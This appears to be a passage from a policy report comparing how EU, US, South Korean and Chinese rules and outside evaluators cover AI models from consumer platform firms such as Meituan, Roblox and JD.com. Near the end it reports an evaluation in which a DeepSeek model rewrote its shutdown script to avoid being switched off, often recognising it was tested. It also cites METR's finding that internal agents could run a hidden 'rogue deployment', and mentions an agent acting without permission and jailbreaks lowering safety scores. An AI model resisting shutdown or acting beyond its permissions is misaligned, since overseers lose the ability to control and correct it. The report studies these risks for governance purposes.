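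New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating the development of frontier AI models*. The compute and revenue tests are the same as California's. The amendment text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

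South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Korean compute threshold is also 10²⁶ FLOP. Operators of systems above it may have to plan how to manage risks over a system's life, protect users and report the results to the science ministry, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A draft safety notice added risk-based criteria to the compute threshold, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

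Other parts of the Korean law apply regardless of compute. Companies have to tell users when a product uses generative AI, and they have extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care. The law covers foreign companies whose systems affect people in Korea. A foreign company without a local address needs a representative there if it has total revenue above 1 trillion won (about $750 million), AI revenue above 10 billion won or at least a million daily Korean users, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The official guidance counts some modifications as developing an AI system, so a company that fine-tunes a model may count as a developer, not only a user. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported in 2025 that the ministry planned to defer fines for at least a year.

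The table shows how laws outside China most likely apply to LongCat-2.0, Cube 3D and a company that fine-tunes an open model in the ordinary way.

| Rule | Compute line | LongCat-2.0 | Cube 3D | Ordinary fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Probably bound, with the open-source exemption in doubt | Not bound | Not bound |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Too close to call | Not bound | Not bound |
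| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10²⁶ | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| South Korea, safety duties | 10²⁶ | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| South Korea, generative AI notices | None | Bound if Meituan offers it as a service in Korea | Probably bound in games offered in Korea | Bound if it offers a service in Korea |

### Laws that apply whatever the compute

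A company whose model is too small for any of these thresholds can still break the law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including false claims about how safe a chatbot is. The federal children's privacy rule, COPPA, requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from children under 13. When the FTC revised the rule in 2025, it explained that a company needs separate consent to pass this data to another company to train AI. The separate consent requirement matters a great deal to Roblox, but it does not stop a company from training its own models on data that parents have agreed to share.

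In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of content harmful to children. The regulator, Ofcom, explained in 2024 that the Act treats AI-generated content that users share on a platform like anything else they post. Roblox therefore has the same duties for an obscene object whether a player drew it or generated it with Cube. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes similar duties, which are strictest for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Pinterest, TikTok, AliExpress and Amazon's store.

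General laws can apply to AI products, as the case of Snap's chatbot My AI shows. The chatbot gave a supposed 15-year-old advice on hiding the smell of alcohol. British data protection law requires a company to assess the risks before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to endanger people's rights. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, issued a preliminary notice against Snap. It had provisionally found that Snap did not adequately assess My AI's risks before launch, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw the chatbot in Britain until it had done a proper assessment.

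Snap submitted a revised assessment that November. The ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a fine or an order because it was satisfied that Snap had reviewed the risks more thoroughly and put suitable protections in place. It warned other companies that it would keep watching how they assess generative AI before release.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) acted within eight months of the launch of Snap's chatbot, My AI. It did not need to know how much compute was used to train the model or who had built it (OpenAI). The case was about whether Snap had assessed the risks to people's data, not how often My AI gave teenagers bad advice. A company could assess those risks well and still release a chatbot that gives bad advice.

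American regulators have gone less far with Snap. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) referred a complaint about My AI's risks to young users to the Justice Department. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman days later, objected to the referral. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Meta, Instagram, Snap, OpenAI, Alphabet, xAI and Character.AI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders were part of a study, which can lead to enforcement but is not an accusation of lawbreaking.

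The best-known inquiries of 2026 concern frontier labs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The FTC said that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony, so its inquiry may extend beyond those two. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents.

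Social and gaming platforms have faced inquiries under other laws. In January 2026 the European Commission began investigating the social network X under the Digital Services Act over sexualized images that users had made with the Grok chatbot. Louisiana sued Roblox over child safety in August 2025, but its complaint is about adults who prey on children, not Cube. No American or European regulator is publicly known to have opened an inquiry into Meituan's LongCat models.

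These laws suit an app better than a set of model weights. A regulator can protect Roblox's customers and order Roblox to check their accounts. A developer in Texas who downloads LongCat-2.0 is not Meituan's customer in any ordinary sense, and no consumer law requires Meituan to find out whether the model can break into a computer network.

### The argument over thresholds

Supporters of compute thresholds can point out that the thresholds burden few companies. A university group or a start-up can tell with one multiplication that its training compute is far below 10²⁵. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to AGORA. A test based on capability would require expensive and disputed evaluations, and a company would learn the result only after training, so it is less practical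 than it sounds. If the main worry is biological weapons and large cyberattacks, it makes sense to look first at the models trained with the most compute.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the thresholds. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, calls Korea's compute threshold a blunt obligation and favors oversight based on how systems perform. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the same law reaches too few companies, because its revenue and user tests for requiring a local representative exclude all but the largest foreign firms.

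Distillation is the most obvious way to avoid a threshold. A student model can acquire much of a stronger model's skill for a fraction of the compute, and the EU does not count the teacher's training. New York's first version of the RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The definition in the replacement text does not mention distillation, so the legislature dropped the one rule that might have covered the kind of copying that three American agencies complained about six months later.

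Efficiency gains weaken a fixed compute threshold even when nobody is trying to avoid it. In 2024, Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, nearly four times the estimate for LongCat-2.0, a much stronger model. LongCat-2.0's mixture-of-experts design accounts for part of the difference. California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds at ten times the EU's, so a company could sell or publish a coding agent a few months behind Anthropic's without any of the three requiring a risk assessment.

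The laws can be updated. The European Commission can change its threshold or designate a particular model. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. The EU's approach is better because its threshold only creates a presumption, so a capable model below it can still face the full duties. A simple improvement would be to add a second trigger, such as a score close to the leading models' on a few public benchmarks for coding and science. Companies such as Meituan already publish those scores on launch day, but outsiders have to guess how much compute they used.

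## What Chinese rules require

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan are all Chinese, so China's rules cover many of the largest models from consumer platform firms. The rules for chatbots have no compute threshold. A company's duties begin when it offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, so the rules apply to a small shopping assistant as well as to Meituan's LongCat-2.5.

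The central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. That wording comes from older social media rules. In practice, a company that opens a chatbot to everyone has to expect Article 17 to apply.

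### Testing and registration

The company first tests itself against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard developed from a February 2024 document by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. "GB/T" means a standard is formally only recommended, but a company that ignores this one is very unlikely to be able to register its service.

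The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of "core socialist values", includes subversion, separatism, terrorism, violence and pornography. The second is discrimination. The third covers commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and the fourth covers infringements of people's rights, including privacy and health. The fifth is inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. Several categories in JDSec, JD.com's own jailbreak test, closely match these groups.

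A company has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, as Colville, in *_China_Chatbot_26*, explains. TC260's 2024 document sets these minimums for the tests:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% acceptable |
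| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The test in the last row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing every question about China.

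The 90% requirement applies to the whole sample, so a model can pass even if it fails every question on some risks. If a company spreads 1,000 questions evenly over 31 risks, a model could fail all of the roughly 97 questions on three risks and still pass. LongCat-Flash scored below 90 in two of Meituan's four safety categories, but Meituan wrote those questions and may have made them harder than the standard requires.

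The company then applies to the CAC's office in its province. The application includes the self-assessment, the user agreement, the instructions for people who label training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Officials also question the model. Colville cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who describes CAC staff repeatedly asking new models about the most sensitive political topics of the day. If the provincial office is satisfied, it sends the application to the national CAC, which makes the final decision. An app that only calls a registered model through an API goes through a lighter local procedure.

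The CAC publishes a list of registered services with each one's model name, company, province and date. The list had 302 services by the end of 2024. An app must also display its model's name and registration number. The CAC does not publish the self-assessment, the questions, the scores or any changes that officials demanded.

Outsiders should therefore be careful about what they infer from the thin LongCat-2.0 model card. To register a chatbot based on that model, Meituan would have had to give officials test results and training-data information that it has never published.

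### Labels and incidents

Since September 1, 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. Content that could mislead people, such as a realistic face or a cloned voice, needs a label that people can see or hear. In an image, the label's text must be at least 5% as tall as the image's shorter side. Generated files also need a hidden label in their metadata that identifies the provider. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

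Platforms have to check for these labels when people upload content. If a video's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform has to tell viewers. If the only evidence is the user's statement, the platform marks the video as possibly AI-generated. If the platform's software finds traces of AI but there is no other evidence, it marks the video as suspected of being AI-generated. Kuaishou has the duties of both a generator provider and a platform, because it makes the video generator Kling and runs an app where people post the results. Screenshots and screen recordings usually lose the hidden label because they don't copy the metadata.

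When a provider discovers that its service has produced illegal content, the Interim Measures require it to stop generating and spreading the content, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service to break the law, the provider must warn, restrict or suspend that user and report this too.

Separate CAC rules on cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. Ordinary network operators must report a serious incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data, within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. These deadlines are much shorter than New York's 72 hours or California's usual 15 days, but the Chinese rules were written for leaks, outages and attacks, and do not fit well when an agent quietly misleads its user. TC260 published a guide to classifying and handling AI incidents in September 2025,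 according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, but it is only guidance. The newsletter also describes the AI provisions in the revised Cybersecurity Law as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for AI developers.

Courts can also hold companies liable for harm, and the Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion on when they should, Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. If the AI exists only as software, a victim has to show that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers' and providers' duty of care grows relative to users' as a system becomes more autonomous. That could matter for shopping agents that spend customers' money.

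### Internal use and weights published abroad

The Interim Measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Meituan, for example, could use a model to help its own programmers or plan courier routes without registering it. This exemption is reasonable for rules about public opinion, but an agent with access to a company's servers can do damage even if no customer uses it.

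In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions partly filled this gap by issuing ethics review measures that cover development as well as public services. The measures require companies, universities and research institutes to set up committees to review AI projects before they go ahead. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that an earlier draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit". However, a company can staff its own committee, and detailed review standards were still to come.

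The Interim Measures do not mention weights that a company publishes abroad. Uploading a model to Hugging Face, which people in mainland China cannot normally reach, is hard to describe as a service to the Chinese public. A company that also runs the model in a Chinese app has to register that app, but the registration does not control what happens to the downloaded weights.

Colville explains that Chinese companies add a layer of controls to the models they host, so DeepSeek's website may refuse to discuss Tiananmen while a downloaded copy gives a long, carefully guided answer. In August 2025, Colville used an outside host to ask DeepSeek-R1-0528 five times about exchange programs that preserve Uyghur culture. The model gave the official line three times and a fairly neutral answer twice. The neutral answers probably failed the standards of the Cyberspace Administration of China, though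 five attempts are too few to estimate how often this happens.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models and track their spread. They don't think such models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that this could change quickly if capabilities jump, according to AI Safety in China. They propose a permanent national center to assess these risks. The Jamestown Foundation expects Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models.

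### The rules on human-like services

On April 10, 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for "anthropomorphic" AI services, which took effect on July 15. They cover services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", such as AI companions. AI Safety in China summarizes the main duties:

- A provider must intervene when a user is in serious danger, for example from suicidal thoughts, and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The December 2025 draft had required a human to take over the conversation.
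- A provider must offer separate modes for minors of different ages and get a parent's consent for users under 14.
- A provider may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual family members or other virtual intimate relationships.
- Content for minors must not encourage them to imitate unsafe behavior, provoke extreme emotions or lead to bad habits.

Around the start of July, Alibaba said it would take the agent features of its Qwen app offline until it worked out how to comply. ByteDance then announced the same for its Doubao app, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026).

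This is puzzling because the rules exempt productivity assistants and educational tutors, and none of the duties above prohibits an agent from booking a train or writing code. The explanation may be that Chinese chat apps also use the word for "agent", 智能体, for characters that users design and talk to, such as a virtual girlfriend or a historical figure. These characters can easily fall under the rules, and a platform that lets anyone create them can't quickly tell which ones act as a teenager's boyfriend.

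If this explanation is right, the withdrawals are weak evidence of how China regulates agents that shop or write software. But the rules did lead two of China's largest technology companies to remove a feature before the deadline.

### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, 2026, under the CAC's guidance. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the framework is meant to build consensus and improve the country's ability to deal with AI risks. The framework is not legally binding on companies.

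TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers much more than the registration test. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from using it and the wider effects on society, and recommends technical and management measures. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control. The preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and more capable. It also describes AI systems that are starting to improve themselves, and asks whether they could develop beyond what people can predict and control. A long appendix sets out how to manage the risks of agents, and separate guidelines cover developing, deploying, running and using models.

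The framework also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". A company can therefore cite it to support a fast release, although the framework's stated starting point is preventing serious risks.

### The export controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Companies could not export technologies classed as prohibited and would need a license to export those classed as restricted. According to the commerce ministry's published answers, the prohibited group includes AI-driven technology for generating and altering malicious code, and the restricted group includes AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities.

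Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft item by item. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests:

| Test | Threshold | LongCat-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Probably below; the estimate for LongCat-2.0 is about a tenth of this |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Below, at 1.6 trillion |
| Ability | Top 10 in the world on mainstream public evaluations when exported | Unclear |

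The compute threshold is the same as California's, New York's and South Korea's. The third test would cover efficient models that the first two miss, but it doesn't specify which evaluations count. LongCat-2.5 ranked first on BrowseComp in Meituan's own comparison, and it isn't clear whether one good result would be enough to meet the test. The draft also restricts advanced agent systems, which it describes as those that can split a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools.

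These limits would apply only when technology leaves China. According to Xinhua's account of the ministry's answers, installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad counts as exporting it, but letting a foreign customer use it through an API, a website or an app does not. A company that publishes a restricted model's weights would get an automatic license, which the ministry says would allow export almost as soon as the company files. Technology that is already public is exempt, so LongCat-2.0, published in July, would be unaffected.

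The consultation closed on November 15, and there was no final list as of October 28. But since October 16, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting anything on the draft list. This is separate from registering a chatbot with the CAC, and it is not a license. The AI developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that it had registered for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. Meituan published LongCat-2.5's weights on November 9, so it had to register first if the model met any of the tests.

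Beijing had considered broader restrictions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, cites the agency's July report that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to China's best models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) notes that the draft would at least give companies expanding overseas clearer limits. But the published conditions for an automatic license do not include a test of whether the model is dangerous.

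| Rule | Status | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Assess and register public services |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Formally recommended, needed in practice to register | Test the data and the model's answers |
| Labeling measures, 2025 | Binding | Label generated content |
| Ethics review measures, 2026 | Binding | Review projects before they start |
| Rules on human-like services, 2026 | Binding | Protect users of companion services, especially minors |
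| Framework 3.0, 2026 | Guidance | None |
| Export controls, 2026 | Draft, with a binding duty to register | Get a license for restricted technology |

### How strict the rules are

China is stricter than most Western countries about who needs permission. A Chinese company must get the regulator's agreement before opening a chatbot to the public, even if the model is small. The EU lets companies put a model on the market without prior approval, and California mainly requires them to publish documents and report incidents. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a system in which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release. The system is voluntary, and the order rejects mandatory licensing, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*.

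The regulator's checks are much narrower. None of the 31 risks specifically covers helping someone build a biological weapon, break into a network or run an agent that escapes human control. Some of these requests would fall under terrorism or the catch-all for illegal content, but a set of questions and answers cannot show what LongCat-2.5 would do if given a command line and several hours to work.

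Companies seem to have adapted to these rules. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written for the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Graylin found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. People close to the regulators defined safety as security and control of information. The labs mostly did not prioritize the risk of losing control of AI, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. These impressions fit the contents of the standard, but they come from one conference, and Graylin does not single out consumer platform firms.

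Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions make safety worse, because labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. This may be true of long agent tests, but multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge take little computing power, so a shortage is a poor excuse for skipping them.

There is good evidence that officials now take severe risks more seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warn about. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, and its chair, Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Government agencies also issued several warnings about OpenClaw, a popular autonomous agent, one of which covered prompt injection, a direct danger to shopping assistants.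 In September, AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had highlighted loss of control and the combination of AI and biology.

Most of this is still guidance, warnings and plans. The registration test covers many of the likely harms from a product-search model like JD.com's SIA, and it is more demanding than anything American law requires of such a model. But it does not cover the most serious of the likely harms from a coding agent like LongCat-2.5.

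China could close part of this gap without a new law. The CAC can already refuse to register a service, so adding dangerous-capability and agent tests to the standard would put pressure on every company that wants to launch a service. TC260 has proposed eight standards for agents and wants to finish six of them, including one on security testing, within one to two years. Even then, a company that only published its weights abroad could avoid the tests unless the government also required them for the export license.

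## Who checks these firms from outside

Alibaba appears in six recent outside assessments of AI developers, but Meituan is not in the published company lists or main findings of any of them. This is mostly because evaluators choose companies by leaderboard rank, nationality, or willingness to register or pay for a test.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The institute chose them using the April 11 rankings on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. It also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier models, and it wanted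 at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

The institute applied these criteria flexibly. DeepSeek had no model near the top of the rankings in April, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. Mistral, the only European company, received the lowest grade of the nine.

Tencent, ByteDance, Meituan and Roblox are not in the index. Meituan opened the preview of LongCat-2.0 13 days after the institute took its rankings, and announced the finished model almost four weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3. Roblox's Cube 3D was unlikely to qualify through a chatbot ranking. The institute gives no specific reason for leaving out Tencent or ByteDance.

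The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best.

| Domain | Indicators | Example | Anthropic | Meta | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations | C+ | D+ | F |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on public safety benchmarks | B- | D- | C- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable risk thresholds | B- | C- | D- |
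| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling far more capable systems | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection of whistleblowers | B | D+ | D- |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing a chatbot's standing instructions | B+ | D+ | D |
| Overall | 37 | | C+ (2.66) | D+ (1.32) | D- (0.87) |

Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

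The reviewers gave Alibaba an F in risk assessment because they found little to assess, but Alibaba may still have run tests. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Alibaba also hurt its grade by not answering the institute's survey, which fills gaps in the public evidence and counts as one of the 37 indicators.

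Alibaba did better where the reviewers could look at results. They found that its benchmark scores were stronger than expected and that it disclosed misaligned behavior more openly than its peers. They also credited it with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. On current harms, it scored higher than Meta, which lost marks for child safety problems that had led to a $375 million jury verdict.

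The institute's choice of indicators reflects its priorities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute organized that statement, so the indicator partly measures agreement with its campaign.

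### Indicators that suit a shopping or game model

Several indicators in the index would make little sense for a specialized model. One covers human uplift trials, which measure whether people perform a dangerous task better with a model's help than without it. Such a trial would be pointless for Cube 3D or for JD.com's shopping-search model, SIA, and so would a plan for controlling superhuman systems. Cube 3D could not be tested on most of the index's safety benchmarks, because they consist of written questions.

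Other indicators, such as user privacy, response to serious incidents, rewards for reporting flaws, and whistleblower protection, would work well for almost any consumer company. Watermarking probably matters more for Kuaishou's video generator, Kling, than for a chatbot that writes emails.

But the index has no indicator for how reliably a company identifies children, how often its filters fail, or whether a shopping assistant discloses that a restaurant paid for its position. The institute calls its benchmark results "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture" and plans to cover more kinds of harm. Even Alibaba's grade is of little use for judging shopping. The institute recommends that the company publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy and do more than regulators require. It gives nearly the same advice to DeepSeek and Z.ai, which do not run shopping sites.

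Almost all 37 indicators would suit LongCat-2.5, since it is a general-purpose coding agent.

### Tests of the models themselves

Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, runs its own tests. In 2025 it launched a platform that monitored models from 15 developers for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

In each area, a model gets a capability score, based on tests of what it could do, and a safety score, based on tests such as whether it refuses harmful requests. The risk index rises with the capability score and falls with the safety score. If two models are equally good at finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure, but one refuses nine out of ten dangerous biology requests and the other refuses only three, the second gets the higher risk index.

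In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia found that the biological risk index of Tencent's Hunyuan models had risen steeply over the past year. The cyber, biological and chemical risk indices of Alibaba's Qwen models had spiked early and then declined. The biological index can rise because a model knows more biology, refuses less, or both, and it does not measure the probability of an attack. Weak refusals were common at the time. Only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the prompts in one harmful biology set.

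The Hunyuan result is a year old but still useful, because the Future of Life Institute does not grade Tencent and a review of company documents would probably have missed the trend. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19 and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold, though changes in the platform's method may explain some of the increase. These trends are industry-wide, so Tencent's current models could be better or worse than the 2025 result suggests.

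A developer can also pay for an outside test. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) describes one that DeepSeek commissioned. Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek had no right to change or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the fee in advance. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, but not with any from a consumer platform firm.

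Outside evaluators found that DeepSeek's model was less capable of causing serious harm than the strongest open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Additional guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, but they offer little protection when people run the weights without them.

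In the shutdown tests, the model without guardrails rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. Concordia urges caution about this result because the model often recognized that it was being tested.

Concordia's report on DeepSeek is the clearest example of what Meituan could commission for LongCat. Concordia used only DeepSeek's API, so an outside group could run many of the same tests on LongCat without Meituan's help. But the work takes time. If the "0813" in the tested model's name stands for August 13, Concordia published its report 15 weeks after that date, whereas Meituan published the weights of LongCat-2.5 one week after launching the finished model.

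The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, published risk ratings for 15 models in July 2025, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding. Nine of the models were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

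CAICT left out the names in most of its published results. Eleven of the 15 models were rated medium or high, and only six of the 15 came from companies other than Alibaba, so at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated medium or high. A business choosing between Qwen models still can't tell which ones were.

CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 tests, which it planned to run in June and July before issuing certificates and publicizing the results. Because companies volunteer, testers have their cooperation, but a company that expects a bad result can stay away. The government may eventually rely less on volunteers. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that Chinese authorities had begun building a state-led benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

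Meta has had a much deeper check than any of these. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Meta and three frontier labs, along with some nonpublic information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Testing a public chatbot could not establish this, because it depends on what agents can access inside the company. Meituan, Alibaba and Tencent may also use their models internally, but METR's study did not include them.

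### Studies of Chinese developers and of disclosure

In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Red Lines*, a study of Chinese AI. It assesses seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. It concludes that their systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. *Red Lines* does not assess ByteDance, although it describes the company's new models and its place in China's competition for AI users. The study came out almost three weeks before LongCat-2.0.

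CNAS studies threats to American national security, so it looks for censorship, espionage and dependence on Chinese technology as well as weak safeguards. Some of these concerns have little to do with whether a model is safe for its users, and an equally capable model from an American retailer would fall outside the study. But CNAS also proposes judging systems by what they can do rather than by how far they trail the leaders, and that argument applies to companies everywhere. By that standard, a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if Anthropic has a more capable one.

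CNAS also wants the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. By June the department had published only three assessments, all weeks or months late. The proposed rule could cover LongCat, although CNAS's own list does not. Three days is only enough time for automated tests and an initial review by experts.

Other reviewers examine what companies disclose. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters. The results appeared at or before launch for only nine models. The companies may have tested more models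 privately.

Many of the 857 releases were probably small or specialized models, in which case the percentage makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. The nine companies together published only nine results before launch in more than five years, which is harder to excuse. Meituan was not in the sample. If it had been, LongCat-Flash would probably have counted among the few models with results because it has four published safety scores, but LongCat-2.0 would not have counted based on its model card.

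Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about a model's data, training, abilities and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute and how people use their models.

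The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers 13 companies, including Alibaba, Amazon and Meta. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image generator company Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that a developer can disclose nearly everything on the index's list and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to companies, which can demand documentation more easily than consumers can.

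### Voluntary commitments and what followed

Amazon, Meta and Naver signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish frameworks that set thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

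All three companies have published a framework. Naver's, from June 2024, sets a goal of evaluating its most advanced systems every three months, and sooner if performance increases sixfold. The schedule is clear, but METR could find no capability thresholds, so it is unclear what result would make the company hold back a model.

Besides publishing a policy, Amazon reported in July 2025 that it had evaluated its Nova Premier model under its framework, using automated tests, expert attacks and uplift studies. It concluded that the model was safe to release. This is the most direct evidence that a company best known for shopping can test models as a frontier lab does. But Amazon judged its own model against its own thresholds, and it has a large cloud business that most retailers lack.

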